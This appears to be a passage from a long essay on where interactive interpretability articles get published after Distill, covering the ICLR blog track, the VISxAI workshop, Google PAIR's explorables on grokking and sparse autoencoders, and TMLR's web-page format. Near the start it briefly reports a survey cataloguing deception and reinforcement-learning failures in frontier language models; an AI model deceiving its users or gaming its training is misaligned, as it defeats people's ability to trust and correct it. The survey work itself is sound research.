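The remaining posts include several surveys, which ICLR's 2026 list summarises. *How To Open the Black Box*, by Cao and colleagues, covers three ways of breaking a language model's activity into parts that people can understand. Sparse autoencoders extract a small set of active features from the model's activations. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization splits activity in some layers into components tied to groups of neurons. Cross-layer transcoders follow features from layer to layer. The 2025 survey of vision-language models, which process images as well as text, similarly covers five techniques.

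*Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, by Yang, Yan and Wang, collects examples of deception and other unwanted behaviour in recent models, and ways reinforcement learning goes wrong. Martin and Spillard review subliminal learning, where a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even when the two seem unrelated. They end with the gaps researchers would need to close before such techniques became a practical concern.

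Surveys like these can reduce research debt, but the typical Distill article developed one idea at length. Among the clear cases, *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* (2024) comes closest to this format. It explains and illustrates a single paper's account of how a model learns from examples in its prompt, and adds some new analysis.

### Signs of revision

Several 2026 posts have different abstracts in ICLR's conference programme and on the track's website. The programme seems to preserve the earlier wording, so comparing them gives some idea of what changed before publication. Arditi claims in the programme that induction circuits can "fully" explain the model's performance, but on the website he claims only that such circuits can solve the task, which fits his ablation results better. Yang and colleagues replaced "the Early Stage of Superintelligence" in their title with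 "Frontier LLMs".

A borderline post on adversarial attacks changed much more. In the programme, it reported that attacked inputs were unusually stable in a model's early layers. On the website, it reports that attacks land in unstable regions at layer 12, and that tests on 1,000 examples for each of three types of attack confirmed this.

One would expect such changes if reviewers had questioned broad claims and asked for more evidence, but authors may also have made them unprompted. Some problems remained. For example, Chandna and colleagues' summary still conflicts with the results of their own further run.

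### Who wrote the posts

The seven clear posts from 2026 have 19 authors. Olah, Carter and Satyanarayan are not among them and do not appear elsewhere on that year's programme. Author lists do not show how senior someone is, but some background is available for the two main examples. Arditi had already worked on persona vectors and done research in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fluri began the RLHF project during a 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Chandna later led the experiments and Carroll advised.

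Some very well-known researchers have also written for the track, mostly on other subjects. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, who helped develop diffusion models, co-wrote a 2026 introduction to them. The security researchers Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr contributed to the borderline post on numerical precision. The evidence is too limited to conclude that the track's interpretability and safety authors are mainly newcomers.

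Arditi also posted his piece on LessWrong, where many safety researchers would see it. Chandna and colleagues had posted theirs there six days before the track's submission deadline, so any reviewer who searched for the title could find their names. They could all have published and reached this audience without the track, which added peer review and a place at a major conference.

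## The VISxAI workshop

The Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI) first met in Berlin in October 2018, as part of the data visualisation conference IEEE VIS. It has met every year since, including after Distill stopped publishing. Its founders were Mennatallah El-Assady, Duen Horng (Polo) Chau, Adam Perer, Hendrik Strobelt and Fernanda Viégas. Viégas worked at Google Brain, where Carter and Olah had started Distill. In its early years, the workshop sent its best work to the journal.

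### What authors submit

A submission is a web page or notebook that uses interactive graphics to explain how an AI technique works. The organisers call it an "explainable" or, since 2019, also an "explorable". Authors can use any template, but the organisers suggest a Distill-style post, a page in Idyll (a markup language for interactive articles), or a Jupyter or Observable notebook, which combines code, text and charts. *VISxAI workshop CfP* (Strobelt, 2018), the first call for submissions, listed six examples to learn from, including Goh's article on momentum.

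The organisers made the rules stricter after the first year. In 2018 they wrote that the narrative "should be" visual and interactive, and from 2019 that it "has to be". They accept a conventional paper alongside the narrative, but the narrative must stand on its own, and reviewers may ignore the paper.

An explainable does not have to present a new result. Accepted pieces include a beginner's guide to adversarial attacks and an introduction to k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting data into groups.

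### Review, prizes and publication

VISxAI's process is quick. For the *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025), authors submitted by 6 August, heard back on 8 September and had until 1 October to finish. At Distill, outside review alone could take longer than this. The organisers named 19 reviewers that year for a programme of nine talks. Their calls for submissions contain no scoring sheet like Distill's and no rule on anonymity or conflicts of interest. Two of the nine talks in 2025 had one of that year's reviewers as an author.

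The programmes give the number of accepted talks but not submissions, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated. The first three editions had 12, 11 and 8 talks, and the 2018 edition also had five posters.

Each year the organisers award prizes for the best submissions, along with honourable mentions. At first, they also promised that the best work would earn its authors an invitation to submit an extended version to Distill, "to generate a cite-able publication" (VISxAI, 2018). That wording suggests the organisers did not regard a workshop paper as a citable publication in itself.

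Some work presented at the workshop later appeared in Distill. *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes*, by Görtler, Kehlbeck and Deussen, won the workshop's 2018 prize and was published in Distill in 2019. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger spoke at the 2018 workshop about applying the "grand tour", a way of rotating high-dimensional data, to neural networks, and later published a Distill article on it. Some people were also involved in both venues. Satyanarayan reviewed for the workshop in its first two years, and Olah gave the 2019 keynote on the features and circuits that became the subject of Distill's *Circuits* thread.

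The organisers kept mentioning these invitations, in the past tense, up to VISxAI (2022). They dropped the sentence from the call for VISxAI (2023) and did not announce a replacement journal.

IEEE VIS's *Workshops* (2026) lets workshop organisers choose from several arrangements, from archival papers with a DOI in IEEE Xplore, the publisher's digital library, to notes for use on the day that should not be cited. VISxAI's calls do not specify which applies, so it is unclear what authors can now cite. VISxAI's programme pages for 2018 to 2024 still open, but most of the explainables are on their authors' own sites, and the organisers do not promise a permanent copy.

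The format has influenced at least one other workshop at IEEE VIS. *The 2nd MERCADO Workshop at IEEE VIS 2025* (2025), a proposal for a workshop on remote collaboration around data, invites interactive articles like those at VISxAI. The organisers say that accepted work is not archival, and they encourage authors to reuse it in later publications.

### The ninth edition

The ninth edition will take place in Boston on the afternoon of 9 November 2026. By early October, IEEE VIS had listed the workshop's organisers and aims, but no accepted pieces. The organisers plan to combine explainables with live demonstrations and small group discussions. Of the six organisers, three work at Google DeepMind, Apple and IBM, and three at MIT, Harvard and ETH Zürich.

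The workshop will last three and a half hours, whereas the 2025 edition in Vienna lasted a whole day. The 2026 conference is also a day shorter, and IEEE VIS planned half-day slots for nearly all its workshops, so the change does not necessarily mean that interest has fallen.

VISxAI's position has nevertheless become less secure. In 2022 the conference's executive committee approved it and two other workshops in advance, according to IEEE VIS's *Pre-Approved Workshops* (2022). VISxAI now goes through competitive selection, in which long-running workshops face more scrutiny each time they apply.

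VISxAI also overlaps in subject with VISxGenAI, another IEEE VIS workshop, which began in 2025 and covers generative AI. Its description in IEEE VIS's *Accepted Workshops* (2025) mentioned both interpretability and safety, and Catherine Yeh helped organise both workshops that year. The 2026 description is about AI agents and no longer mentions either field, so the two workshops may compete less than seemed likely at first.

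### Inside a language model in the browser

*Transformer Explainer*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues, was one of the nine talks in 2025. It explains how a trained language model predicts the next word of a text. The model, the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019, runs in the reader's browser, so the numbers on the page come from the model itself and change with the reader's text.

The reader types a sentence, and the page splits it into tokens and draws their path through the model. The path ends in a ranked list of possible next tokens with their probabilities. The reader can open individual steps along the way, the most important of which is attention.

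Each attention head computes three short vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. In GPT-2 small, each contains 64 numbers. The head scores how relevant token j is to token i by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64

It then blocks all tokens that come after i, since the model must not use the words it has to predict. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values v. The page shows these stages as grids of dots, with one row and one column per token, and the upper half of the grid disappears when the model blocks the later tokens.

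A slider controls the temperature T, which determines how adventurous the model's choice of next token is. If the model gives token i a score of zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

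Moving the temperature slider changes the probabilities but not their order. A reader can see this in a few seconds, and it corrects the common idea that a higher temperature gives the model different knowledge.

The piece explains the calculation but not what the model has learned to do with it. A reader can see that one token attends strongly to another, but cannot tell whether the connection affects the prediction. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as Arditi's ablations. The page also doesn't explain how training produced the weights. It prepares readers well for reading interpretability research, but reports no new finding about GPT-2.

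### Interpretability and safety at five editions

The count below covers the talks at the five editions since Distill's editors announced their break. Talks were classified by the same rule as before, mainly from their titles. Pieces that mainly describe a model's design, such as *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, are borderline.

| Year | Talks | Interpretability | Safety | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
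| 2021 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

In total, 14 of the 48 talks (29%) are clearly about interpretability, compared with 23% at Distill and 8% in the ICLR track's 2025 and 2026 editions. The high share is unsurprising, since a workshop on explaining AI should attract more of this work than a general venue. With so few talks per year, changes between editions mean little.

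None of the talks is clearly about safety. The closest are borderline pieces on biased models, data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The other borderline pieces mostly explain a model's predictions without examining its internals in much depth, or describe its design.

The programmes do not include authors' affiliations, so the next table lists one or two established authors for each clear case, with their affiliations at the time, and classifies each piece by its authors' main field.

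| Year | Piece | Authors' main field | Established author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Feature Sonification* | Machine learning | Tom Goldstein, University of Maryland |
| 2021 | *Interactive Similarity Overlays* | Interpretability | Chris Olah, Anthropic |
| 2021 | *Demystifying the Embedding Space of Language Models* | Visualisation | Mennatallah El-Assady, ETH Zürich |
| 2023 | *Understanding and Comparing Multi-Modal Models* | Visualisation | Hendrik Strobelt, IBM |
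| 2023 | *Neighborhood traces* | Visualisation | El-Assady and Strobelt |
| 2023 | *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* | Interpretability | Adam Pearce, Google |
| 2023 | *Diffusion Explainer* | Visualisation | Polo Chau, Georgia Tech |
| 2024 | *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* | Interpretability | Asma Ghandeharioun, Google |
| 2024 | *Explainability Perspectives on a Vision Transformer* | Visualisation | El-Assady |
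| 2025 | *Transformer Explainer* | Visualisation | Chau |
| 2025 | *ESCAPE* | Visualisation | El-Assady |
| 2025 | *Patch Explorer* | Interpretability | David Bau, Northeastern University |
| 2025 | *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* | Unclear | none identified |
| 2025 | *ICL-Scope* | Unclear | none identified |

Visualisation researchers produced half of these pieces, and all seven have a current or former organiser of the workshop (El-Assady, Strobelt or Chau) among their authors. Across the eight editions from 2018 to 2025, 12 of the 79 talks had a serving organiser or steering committee member as an author, and El-Assady was an author of nine of them. The workshop therefore depends heavily on a few laboratories for its interpretability pieces, much as Distill depended on Olah. This does not show favouritism, because the organisers lead research groups that specialise in this kind of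 work, and several of the pieces list many other authors from those groups.

Interpretability researchers contributed four pieces. Two came from the Google team behind the PAIR Explorables, where they also appeared. These researchers have done well when they have submitted. A copy of the 2025 site lists five past winners from 2021, 2023 and 2024 (VISxAI), and four of them are in the table above, including both Google pieces.

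No established safety researcher stands out among the authors, though Javier Rando has since become one. He co-wrote a borderline piece on gender bias in language models in 2022 and later wrote *Do not write that jailbreak paper* for the ICLR track.

### Why so few came from interpretability and safety

Interpretability researchers know about the workshop because its organisers often invite them to speak. Been Kim, Olah, Bau and Martin Wattenberg gave four of the nine keynotes between 2018 and 2025, but few researchers in the field have submitted work.

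Timing does not explain this well. Distill's editors announced their break five weeks before the workshop's final deadline in 2021, so authors with a half-finished interactive article had somewhere to send it. If many had done so, the programme should have grown over the next year or two, but it had eight talks in 2020, nine in 2021 and eight in 2022. Demand may still have risen, since session length may have limited the number of talks and there are no submission figures to check. Location does not seem to matter much either. The free online editions in 2021 and 2023 each had one piece by interpretability researchers, as did the 2024 edition in Florida and the 2025 edition in Vienna.

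IEEE VIS allows researchers to develop workshop papers into full conference papers. That academic credit probably matters more to someone building a career in visualisation than to an interpretability researcher. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the ICLR track does not guarantee a DOI either and still attracted authors such as Arditi.

The two venues differ more in their audience. ICLR draws thousands of machine learning researchers, whereas IEEE VIS gives each workshop a room for around 100 people. VISxAI's attendance is not public, but VISxGenAI's organisers expected 50 to 80 participants (*AI Agents and the Future of VIS*, 2026). An author who wants to reach other interpretability researchers has little reason to present at a visualisation conference.

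The work involved is probably just as important. VISxAI requires the kind of interactive page that Distill's editors had found authors struggled to produce, and its calls offer no help with building one. In his keynote at VISxAI (2021), the Google researcher David Ha said that interactive pages take authors time and energy, and that readers who experiment with a model may find flaws its authors would rather not show. The visualisation laboratories and the Google team already had people who could build such pages, but most interpretability researchers did not. For them, a plain Markdown post for the ICLR track was much less work.

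This fits the editors' view that recognition alone would not produce many more articles. VISxAI had offered review, prizes and an audience since 2018, and it still published only about ten pieces a year after Distill closed. The evidence is less useful for separating the effects of workload and audience, because the ICLR track differs from VISxAI in both. Safety work may be absent because the organisers ask for visual explanations of how AI techniques work. Much safety writing is about what models do and how people should oversee them, which is harder to turn into an interactive figure.

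## Explorable explanations, from Bret Victor to Google PAIR

In March 2011, before either VISxAI or Distill existed, the interface designer Bret Victor described the kind of interactive page that the workshop asks for. *Explorable Explanations* (Victor, 2011) begins with what he called an active reader, someone who asks questions, tries out alternatives and doubts the author's assumptions. Ordinary text gives such readers little help, because they have to stop reading and do their own research to find out whether a different assumption would change the conclusion. Victor thought that people therefore end up trusting or distrusting authors blindly.

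The first of Victor's three proposed devices, the reactive document, is a text with a working model behind it. Readers change a number in a sentence, and the rest of the text updates. His prototype, *Ten Brighter Ideas*, was about saving energy. *meta tools for exploring explanations* (Udell, 2012) quotes one of its claims: if 100% of US households replaced one light bulb with a compact fluorescent, the country would save 11.6 terawatt-hours a year. A reader who thinks only a quarter of households would bother can change 100% to 25%, which by simple proportion reduces the saving to 2.9 terawatt-hours.

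Victor's essay has a more elaborate example, a proposal to charge California's drivers an extra $18 a year to fund state parks. Readers can change the charge, who pays it and who gets free admission. The text then updates the parks' budget and the predicted outcome, which ranges from part-time closures to a surplus. Victor wrote that the people behind the proposal surely had a spreadsheet that did the same calculations, but that nobody can read a spreadsheet as an argument. An author who publishes a reactive document also has to reveal the model, so opponents can challenge its assumptions or publish a rival model.

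An explorable example lets readers vary a case that a textbook would print as a fixed figure. Victor used a digital audio filter with two settings, cutoff frequency and resonance. Readers can drag either setting and watch six descriptions of the filter change. They soon notice that the peak of the response is slightly off from where the textbook formula predicts, because the formula is an approximation.

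Contextual information is for texts with nothing built in for readers to explore. When a reader selects a phrase, search results appear beside it. Victor tried this on a web page that named California as the leading US state for wind power, and found that Texas and Iowa had overtaken it.

Victor did not value interactivity for its own sake. His examples also work as ordinary text for people who touch nothing, and he criticised interactive widgets that leave users to work everything out alone. He proposed a gathering of people who made explorable explanations in a 2014 email, *thinking about a "Explorable Explanations" workshop/conference/something* (Victor, 2014). In it, he wrote that readers should be able to change the model by adjusting the simulation's parameters, not just change the view by zooming in on a chart.

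In a 2024 postscript, Victor complained that people now used the term for any article with interactive pictures. He recommended Distill, but he considered almost all of these articles teaching material. He had meant "a written argument whose assertions are backed by explorable computational models", in which readers could see and edit every assumption and rebut the author by changing the model. Goh's article on momentum is an explorable only in the broad sense, because he was teaching settled mathematics, whereas Victor wanted to help people argue about contested questions such as climate policy.

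### From fairness to the inside of models

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a Google team that works to make machine learning easier to understand and use. In May 2020 it launched AI Explorables, a series of interactive essays that it produces itself. In *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, Pearce (2020) wrote that the essays were mainly for non-experts, who need to ask critical questions about AI but can't follow research papers full of formulas.

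The first two essays were about fairness. In one, readers tune a system that diagnoses a disease and see how making it fairer by one measure affects other measures. The other is about a system that predicts lower grades for women because it has learned from biased data. Hiding students' gender from the system does not always help and can make the bias worse.

The series index, Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained*, listed 15 essays in August 2026. Their one-line descriptions divide up as follows:

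| Main subject | Essays |
|---|---|
| Fairness and the make-up of datasets | 4 |
| Privacy | 4 |
| Uncertainty and unfamiliar data | 2 |
| What a model has learned, with less attention to its internals | 2 |
| Interpretability | 3 |

By the rule applied to the other venues, interpretability accounts for 20% of the series, close to Distill's 23%. No essay is clearly about safety, although those on biased models and leaked training data are borderline. The three interpretability essays are the most recent in the series, from August 2023, July 2024 and October 2025. At the launch, Pearce had promised essays on interpretability, which he described as explaining why a system made a particular decision. The later essays address the harder question of how a model represents and processes information.

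### Grokking, step by step

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a model has memorised its training data. Researchers first noticed it in 2021. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a model that learns to calculate a + b mod 67, which is the remainder after adding two whole numbers from 0 to 66 and dividing by 67. For 40 and 30, the answer is 3.

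Pearce and colleagues randomly divided the 4,489 possible pairs into a training set and a test set. Their model has 24 neurons and 3,216 adjustable weights. It looks up a list of 24 numbers for each input, adds the two lists together and replaces any negative result with zero. It then chooses the answer whose list best matches the result.

The essay opens with a chart of the model's performance on the training and test pairs. The model fits the training pairs early, but its accuracy on the test pairs stays near chance for thousands of steps and then climbs steeply. As readers move the mouse along the chart, a coloured grid shows the model's weights at that point in training. The weights look like noise at first, but by the end each neuron's weights rise and fall in regular waves as the input goes from 0 to 66.

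The article investigates why the change happens by using an easier task whose general solution is known in advance. A model receives 30 random digits, each 0 or 1, and must predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are a distraction. The model first memorises its 1,200 training sequences using all 30 digits. Later, the weights attached to the 27 distracting digits shrink almost to zero.

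The weights shrink because training penalises large weights as well as wrong answers, a technique called weight decay. Memorising takes many large weights, so training gradually replaces them with a solution that needs fewer. Most weights change smoothly, but test performance improves abruptly only when the last distracting weights disappear, so a sudden jump on the chart can result from a gradual change inside the model.

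Readers can also compare results from more than a thousand models trained on this easier task with different settings. With too little weight decay, a model keeps memorising. A moderate amount produces grokking, and a larger amount leads the model straight to the general rule. With too much, it learns nothing. All of these models were trained in advance, and readers who want to train a new one have to use the code linked at the end.

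The remaining question is whether the first model really learned a rule for addition. Pearce and colleagues built a simpler solution to compare it with. They placed the numbers from 0 to 66 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding corresponds to turning. With this head start, a network of five neurons reached perfect accuracy. In an idealised version of this network, the score for each possible answer c is proportional to

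cos(2π(a + b − c)/67)

This is highest when c is the correct answer. They then separated the waves in the original model's weights by frequency, meaning the number of times a wave repeats between 0 and 66. The neurons fell into groups with frequencies of 4, 5, 7 and 26. When plotted, each group formed the same star shape as the simpler network. A group with frequency f contributes roughly

cos(2πf(a + b − c)/67)

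Combining frequencies makes it easier to tell the right answer from its neighbours. With a frequency of 1 alone, an answer off by one scores 0.996, against 1 for the correct answer. If the model's four groups count equally, the wrong answer's average score drops to 0.46.

There is good evidence that the model learned a general rule. It correctly answers pairs it never saw in training, and its weights implement a method that can be written down. The timing also fits, since one group of neurons suddenly formed a star shape as test performance improved after a plateau at 45,000 steps.

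Waves alone would have been weaker evidence, because Pearce and colleagues found another small model that began to generalise and then went back to memorising, even though its weights formed waves. Arditi switched off attention heads, but Pearce and colleagues do not report doing the same with groups of neurons. That matters less here, because this model's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, which leaves little room for a hidden mechanism. It is still unknown whether the largest language models also grok some of their skills.

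### Patchscopes and sparse autoencoders

A Patchscope copies part of a model's internal state into a second run of a model, using a prompt that gets the model to put the copied information into words. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They take the hidden representation of "Wales" (the list of numbers the model uses for that token) from each of the model's 40 layers.

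Their second prompt pairs several names with short descriptions, such as Syria with "Country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. They replace the placeholder with the copied numbers, and the model describes whatever the numbers represent. Another language model scores each description against Wikipedia. Across many names, the original model usually identifies who or what the name refers to within the first 20 layers.

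The same method can extract facts by inserting the representation of "Spain" into a prompt about a country's largest city and checking whether the model answers "Madrid". A correct answer is hard to interpret because the representation may only identify Spain, and the model may then supply "Madrid" from its general knowledge.

The established alternative is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to predict a fact from a hidden representation. Patchscopes, which need no such training, did better than probing in the early layers on seven of eight tasks, while probing did better in some later layers on four. The scoring rule for Patchscopes was generous, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared among the first 20 outputs at any layer tried. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) goes further in the same direction by testing whether a model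 trained to describe its own internals describes them more accurately than other models can.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that translates a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers want this translation because a language model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In the longer list, each number should ideally stand for one concept, or feature.

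The autoencoder has to rebuild the original activations from the longer list. During training it minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. To label a feature, researchers collect examples of text that activate it and ask a language model what the examples have in common. They can then steer the original model by strengthening a feature, such as one for cats, and feeding the altered reconstruction back into the model.

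Readers can search a map of 16,384 features, many of them about programming, from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. A demonstration at the end lets readers steer the model and vary the steering strength. The demonstration is closer to what Victor wanted than a set of stored runs, since readers can try to disprove the claim that a feature means what its label says. The labels still need checking, because a language model wrote them.

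### Who writes and checks the series

Twelve people wrote the three interpretability essays, and Nada Hussein, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon worked on all three. The conference programme for Hussein and colleagues' talk on Patchscopes lists all seven authors under Google or Google Research. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, joined for the essay on sparse autoencoders. The series has brought in established interpretability researchers, but mostly ones who already worked at Google.

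PAIR's index has no call for outside submissions and no account of how the team reviews essays. Each of the three essays ends with thanks to colleagues, and the one on Patchscopes includes an invitation to comment on GitHub. The VISxAI workshop also accepted the essays on grokking and Patchscopes, so outside reviewers checked them, but PAIR had put the Patchscopes essay online three months before the 2024 workshop met.

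The authors did not depend on these essays for academic credit. *Patchscopes*, the research paper behind the 2024 essay *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Own Thinking?*, appeared separately at the machine learning conference ICML. In its publication entry for the essay, Google says the purpose is to explain the idea to an external audience. Google also lists the grokking essay, *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, among its research publications. Publishing an essay alongside a separate paper avoids a conflict that Distill's authors faced, since they could not reuse their Distill material in a conference paper.

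### Do readers learn more?

People who make explorables often assume that readers learn more from them. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformer Explainer*, a paper on the tool of the same name, which runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser. The version published at the CHI conference in April 2026 reports a controlled study with 90 people who knew little about generative AI.

They randomly assigned participants to use the tool, read a well-known illustrated blog post on GPT-2, or watch a popular video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut material irrelevant to the lesson from the post and the videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back.

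The group that used the tool answered more questions correctly than either of the other groups, with a p-value of 0.021 for each comparison. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 2% of the time. The p-values do not measure how much more people learned. The researchers tested only for an advantage to the tool. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the p-values to about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants also rated the tool more highly as a learning experience, but those results would no longer pass the threshold if tested in both directions.

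The study has other limitations. The people who built the tool also ran the study, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning objectives were co-authors. The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants for failing simple checks or spending too little time on the material. Most of these checks screen out people who aren't trying, but if one format bored more people into giving up, excluding them could have distorted the comparison. Participants took the quiz right after the lesson, so it did not measure what they remembered later.

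The study can't isolate the effect of interactivity either, because the tool includes step-by-step text. Cho and colleagues added that text after an earlier trial in which 74% of 145 participants preferred the tool to a blog post, but some found it hard to get started. This supports Victor's view that an author has to guide the reader. The results are encouraging for guided explorables aimed at beginners, but they reveal little about whether an essay like the one on grokking helps researchers, or whether readers become better at challenging an author.

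### An explorable on a company blog

Many explorables come from individuals working without a journal or research group. Red Blob Games, a site of interactive tutorials, cites Bartosz Ciechanowski's illustrated articles and Nicky Case's games as work for a broad audience, and its own guide to hexagonal grids as work for specialists.

A recent example about AI is *Quantization from the ground up*, which Sam Rose wrote for the blog of ngrok, a networking software company. His ngrok author page dates it to 25 March 2026. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely. Rose begins with a model whose 80 billion parameters take up 159.4 gigabytes, or about two bytes (16 bits) each. Using four bits for each would reduce that to about 40 gigabytes.

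Four bits can represent only 16 values. Spread evenly between −1 and 1, these values are 0.13 apart, so rounding changes most parameters only slightly. But if one parameter in the group is 10, the values have to cover the range from −10 to 10 and are 1.33 apart. Every parameter between 0 and 1 then becomes 0.67, and the differences between them are lost. Practical methods therefore often store such outliers separately.

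Readers of the essay can move a slider to see how a computer represents a number in 32 bits. Willison (2026), writing about Rose's essay on his blog in *Quantization from the ground up*, called this the best visual explanation of the subject he had seen. Rose also ran tests on a model with nine billion parameters. He found almost no loss of quality at 8 bits, and at 4 bits the model kept roughly 90% of its original quality, depending on the measure.

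Rose built a following with explorables on his own site before he joined ngrok as a developer educator in September 2025. The company now pays him for work that Distill's authors and editors largely did unpaid. It also has a stake in what he covers, since his job is to help developers get more out of its products.

### What the form achieves without a venue

Explorables can reach a large audience without a journal. Cho and colleagues report more than 490,000 users for *Transformer Explainer*, and their study offers some evidence that beginners learn from it. PAIR's series, which began in 2020, shows that people can keep producing such work for years if an employer supports them. None of this helps a doctoral student who has a good explanation but no designer or salary for writing it, and who needs a publication that a hiring committee will recognise.

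AI tools may help such authors build their explanations. In *explorables*, a collection of his posts on the subject, Willison describes asking Anthropic's Claude for an animation of how word-cloud software arranges words. The animation, which had a slider and could be paused at any frame, made the method clear to him when a written description had not. He also used Claude on his phone to make a page of animated sorting algorithms. When he asked an OpenAI model to check one of the algorithms, he learned from its reply that Claude had produced a simplified version, which would not have been obvious to a reader watching the animation.

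Automatic checks cannot yet reliably replace a reviewer. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) collected 2,497 AI-generated explorables on 127 computer science concepts. Their software maps a page's possible states and the user actions that link them, then compares the map with an ideal one. On one sample, its scores correlated fairly well with human ratings of interactivity (0.73). On a second sample, which they labelled "biased", the correlation was only 0.21 and was not statistically significant. A language model drafted most of the ideal maps, so a high score mainly means that a page resembles an expected design. A knowledgeable person would still need to judge an original way of explaining something.

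## Web-page articles in Transactions on Machine Learning Research

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is a free online journal that now publishes more than a thousand papers a year. Its founders announced it as a companion to the older Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) in December 2021, five months after Distill's editors began their break. Since November 2025 it has accepted web pages with interactive figures, as well as PDFs.

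TMLR's editors first raised the idea of web-page articles when the journal opened. In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) wrote that a journal with no printed edition had a chance to change the format of scientific articles, and planned a committee to study the options. By December 2024 the team was still testing a working version. In *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) hoped to launch it the following year, and noted that they had also mentioned the plan in the two previous annual reports. They described this work together with other improvements to OpenReview, so adapting the submission system may have taken much of the time.

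TMLR announced the format, called "Beyond PDF", on 25 November 2025, three years and eight months after the first post. The journal cited Distill and the ICLR blog posts as models. It closed to all new submissions for the holidays on 2 December, so most authors could not use the format until 6 January 2026.

TMLR has not updated all its instructions to cover web-page articles. In February 2026 its author guidelines still required a PDF made with the journal's LaTeX template. In August its submission instructions still required that template and did not mention Beyond PDF. These are probably oversights, because the TMLR home page was still advertising the format in September, but an author who read only the instructions would conclude that TMLR does not accept web pages.

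### From a folder to a published page

Authors write the article in Markdown or HTML and upload it with its figures to OpenReview as a ZIP file. Software automatically turns it into a web page, so authors should find display faults sooner than they did in the ICLR track's first edition. Uploading a file also avoids the public GitHub record that can identify an author in the ICLR track.

A web page goes through the same double-blind review as a PDF, as described in TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. An action editor, who manages the review and makes the decision, takes on the submission within a week and can desk-reject it. Otherwise the editor assigns at least three reviewers, and the anonymous submission becomes public. The reviews appear together once all three are in, so that reviewers don't influence one another. The authors then have two to four weeks to discuss the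 reviews and can revise the article as often as they need. This is an advantage over the ICLR track, where authors get about three weeks for corrections after the decision.

The action editor accepts the article, accepts it with minor revisions or rejects it. Rejected articles stay online, and their authors can choose to reveal their names, but they can't submit a revised version if they do. TMLR publishes accepted articles as soon as the editor has checked the final version, and allows later changes only in exceptional cases.

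TMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* give about nine weeks as the usual time to a decision, but in 2024 the median was 97 days for papers of up to 12 pages and 113 days for longer ones. Editors often complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. At the 2024 pace, an article submitted on 6 January 2026 would have received a decision in mid-April.

The annual report gives these figures for the journal as a whole:

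| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 550 | over 908 |
| Submissions per month | about 100 | about 150 |
| Acceptance rate, leaving out withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Acceptance rate, including them | 50% | 51% |
| Median days to a decision, short papers | 91 | 97 |
| Survey Certifications | 14 | 28 |
| Reproducibility Certifications | 8 | 22 |

TMLR's acceptance rate of about half is close to the ICLR track's in 2025. The number of papers has kept growing, and ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025* lists 1,432 for that year. A handful of volunteers handled everything at Distill, whereas TMLR had 418 action editors and 2,026 reviewers at the end of 2024, so a few dozen web articles would add little to their work.

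### What the author gains

A TMLR article is an archival publication with conventional academic standing. Authors pay no fees and keep their copyright. OpenReview intends to keep every article online indefinitely, which matters for interactive work because most of VISxAI's pieces depend on their authors' own websites.

Two large indexes, Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals, approved TMLR in January 2025. Several authors had asked for the journal to be indexed because some institutions count only indexed publications. The editors recalled that these included universities in South America and Europe. For some conservative institutions, then, the obstacle may be a journal's absence from a specific database, which a new journal can apply to join. This qualifies the view of Distill's editors that calling something a journal did little to persuade such institutions. The evidence is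 again only what editors remember, but it concerns a specific rule that authors had encountered.

TMLR authors can also reach a conference audience without writing a second paper. Editors and reviewers can recommend an article for a track where authors present work already published in a journal. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three of the largest machine learning conferences, share this track. ICLR selected 75 TMLR papers for such a track in 2025. Distill's authors had no comparable way to present material they could not publish again.

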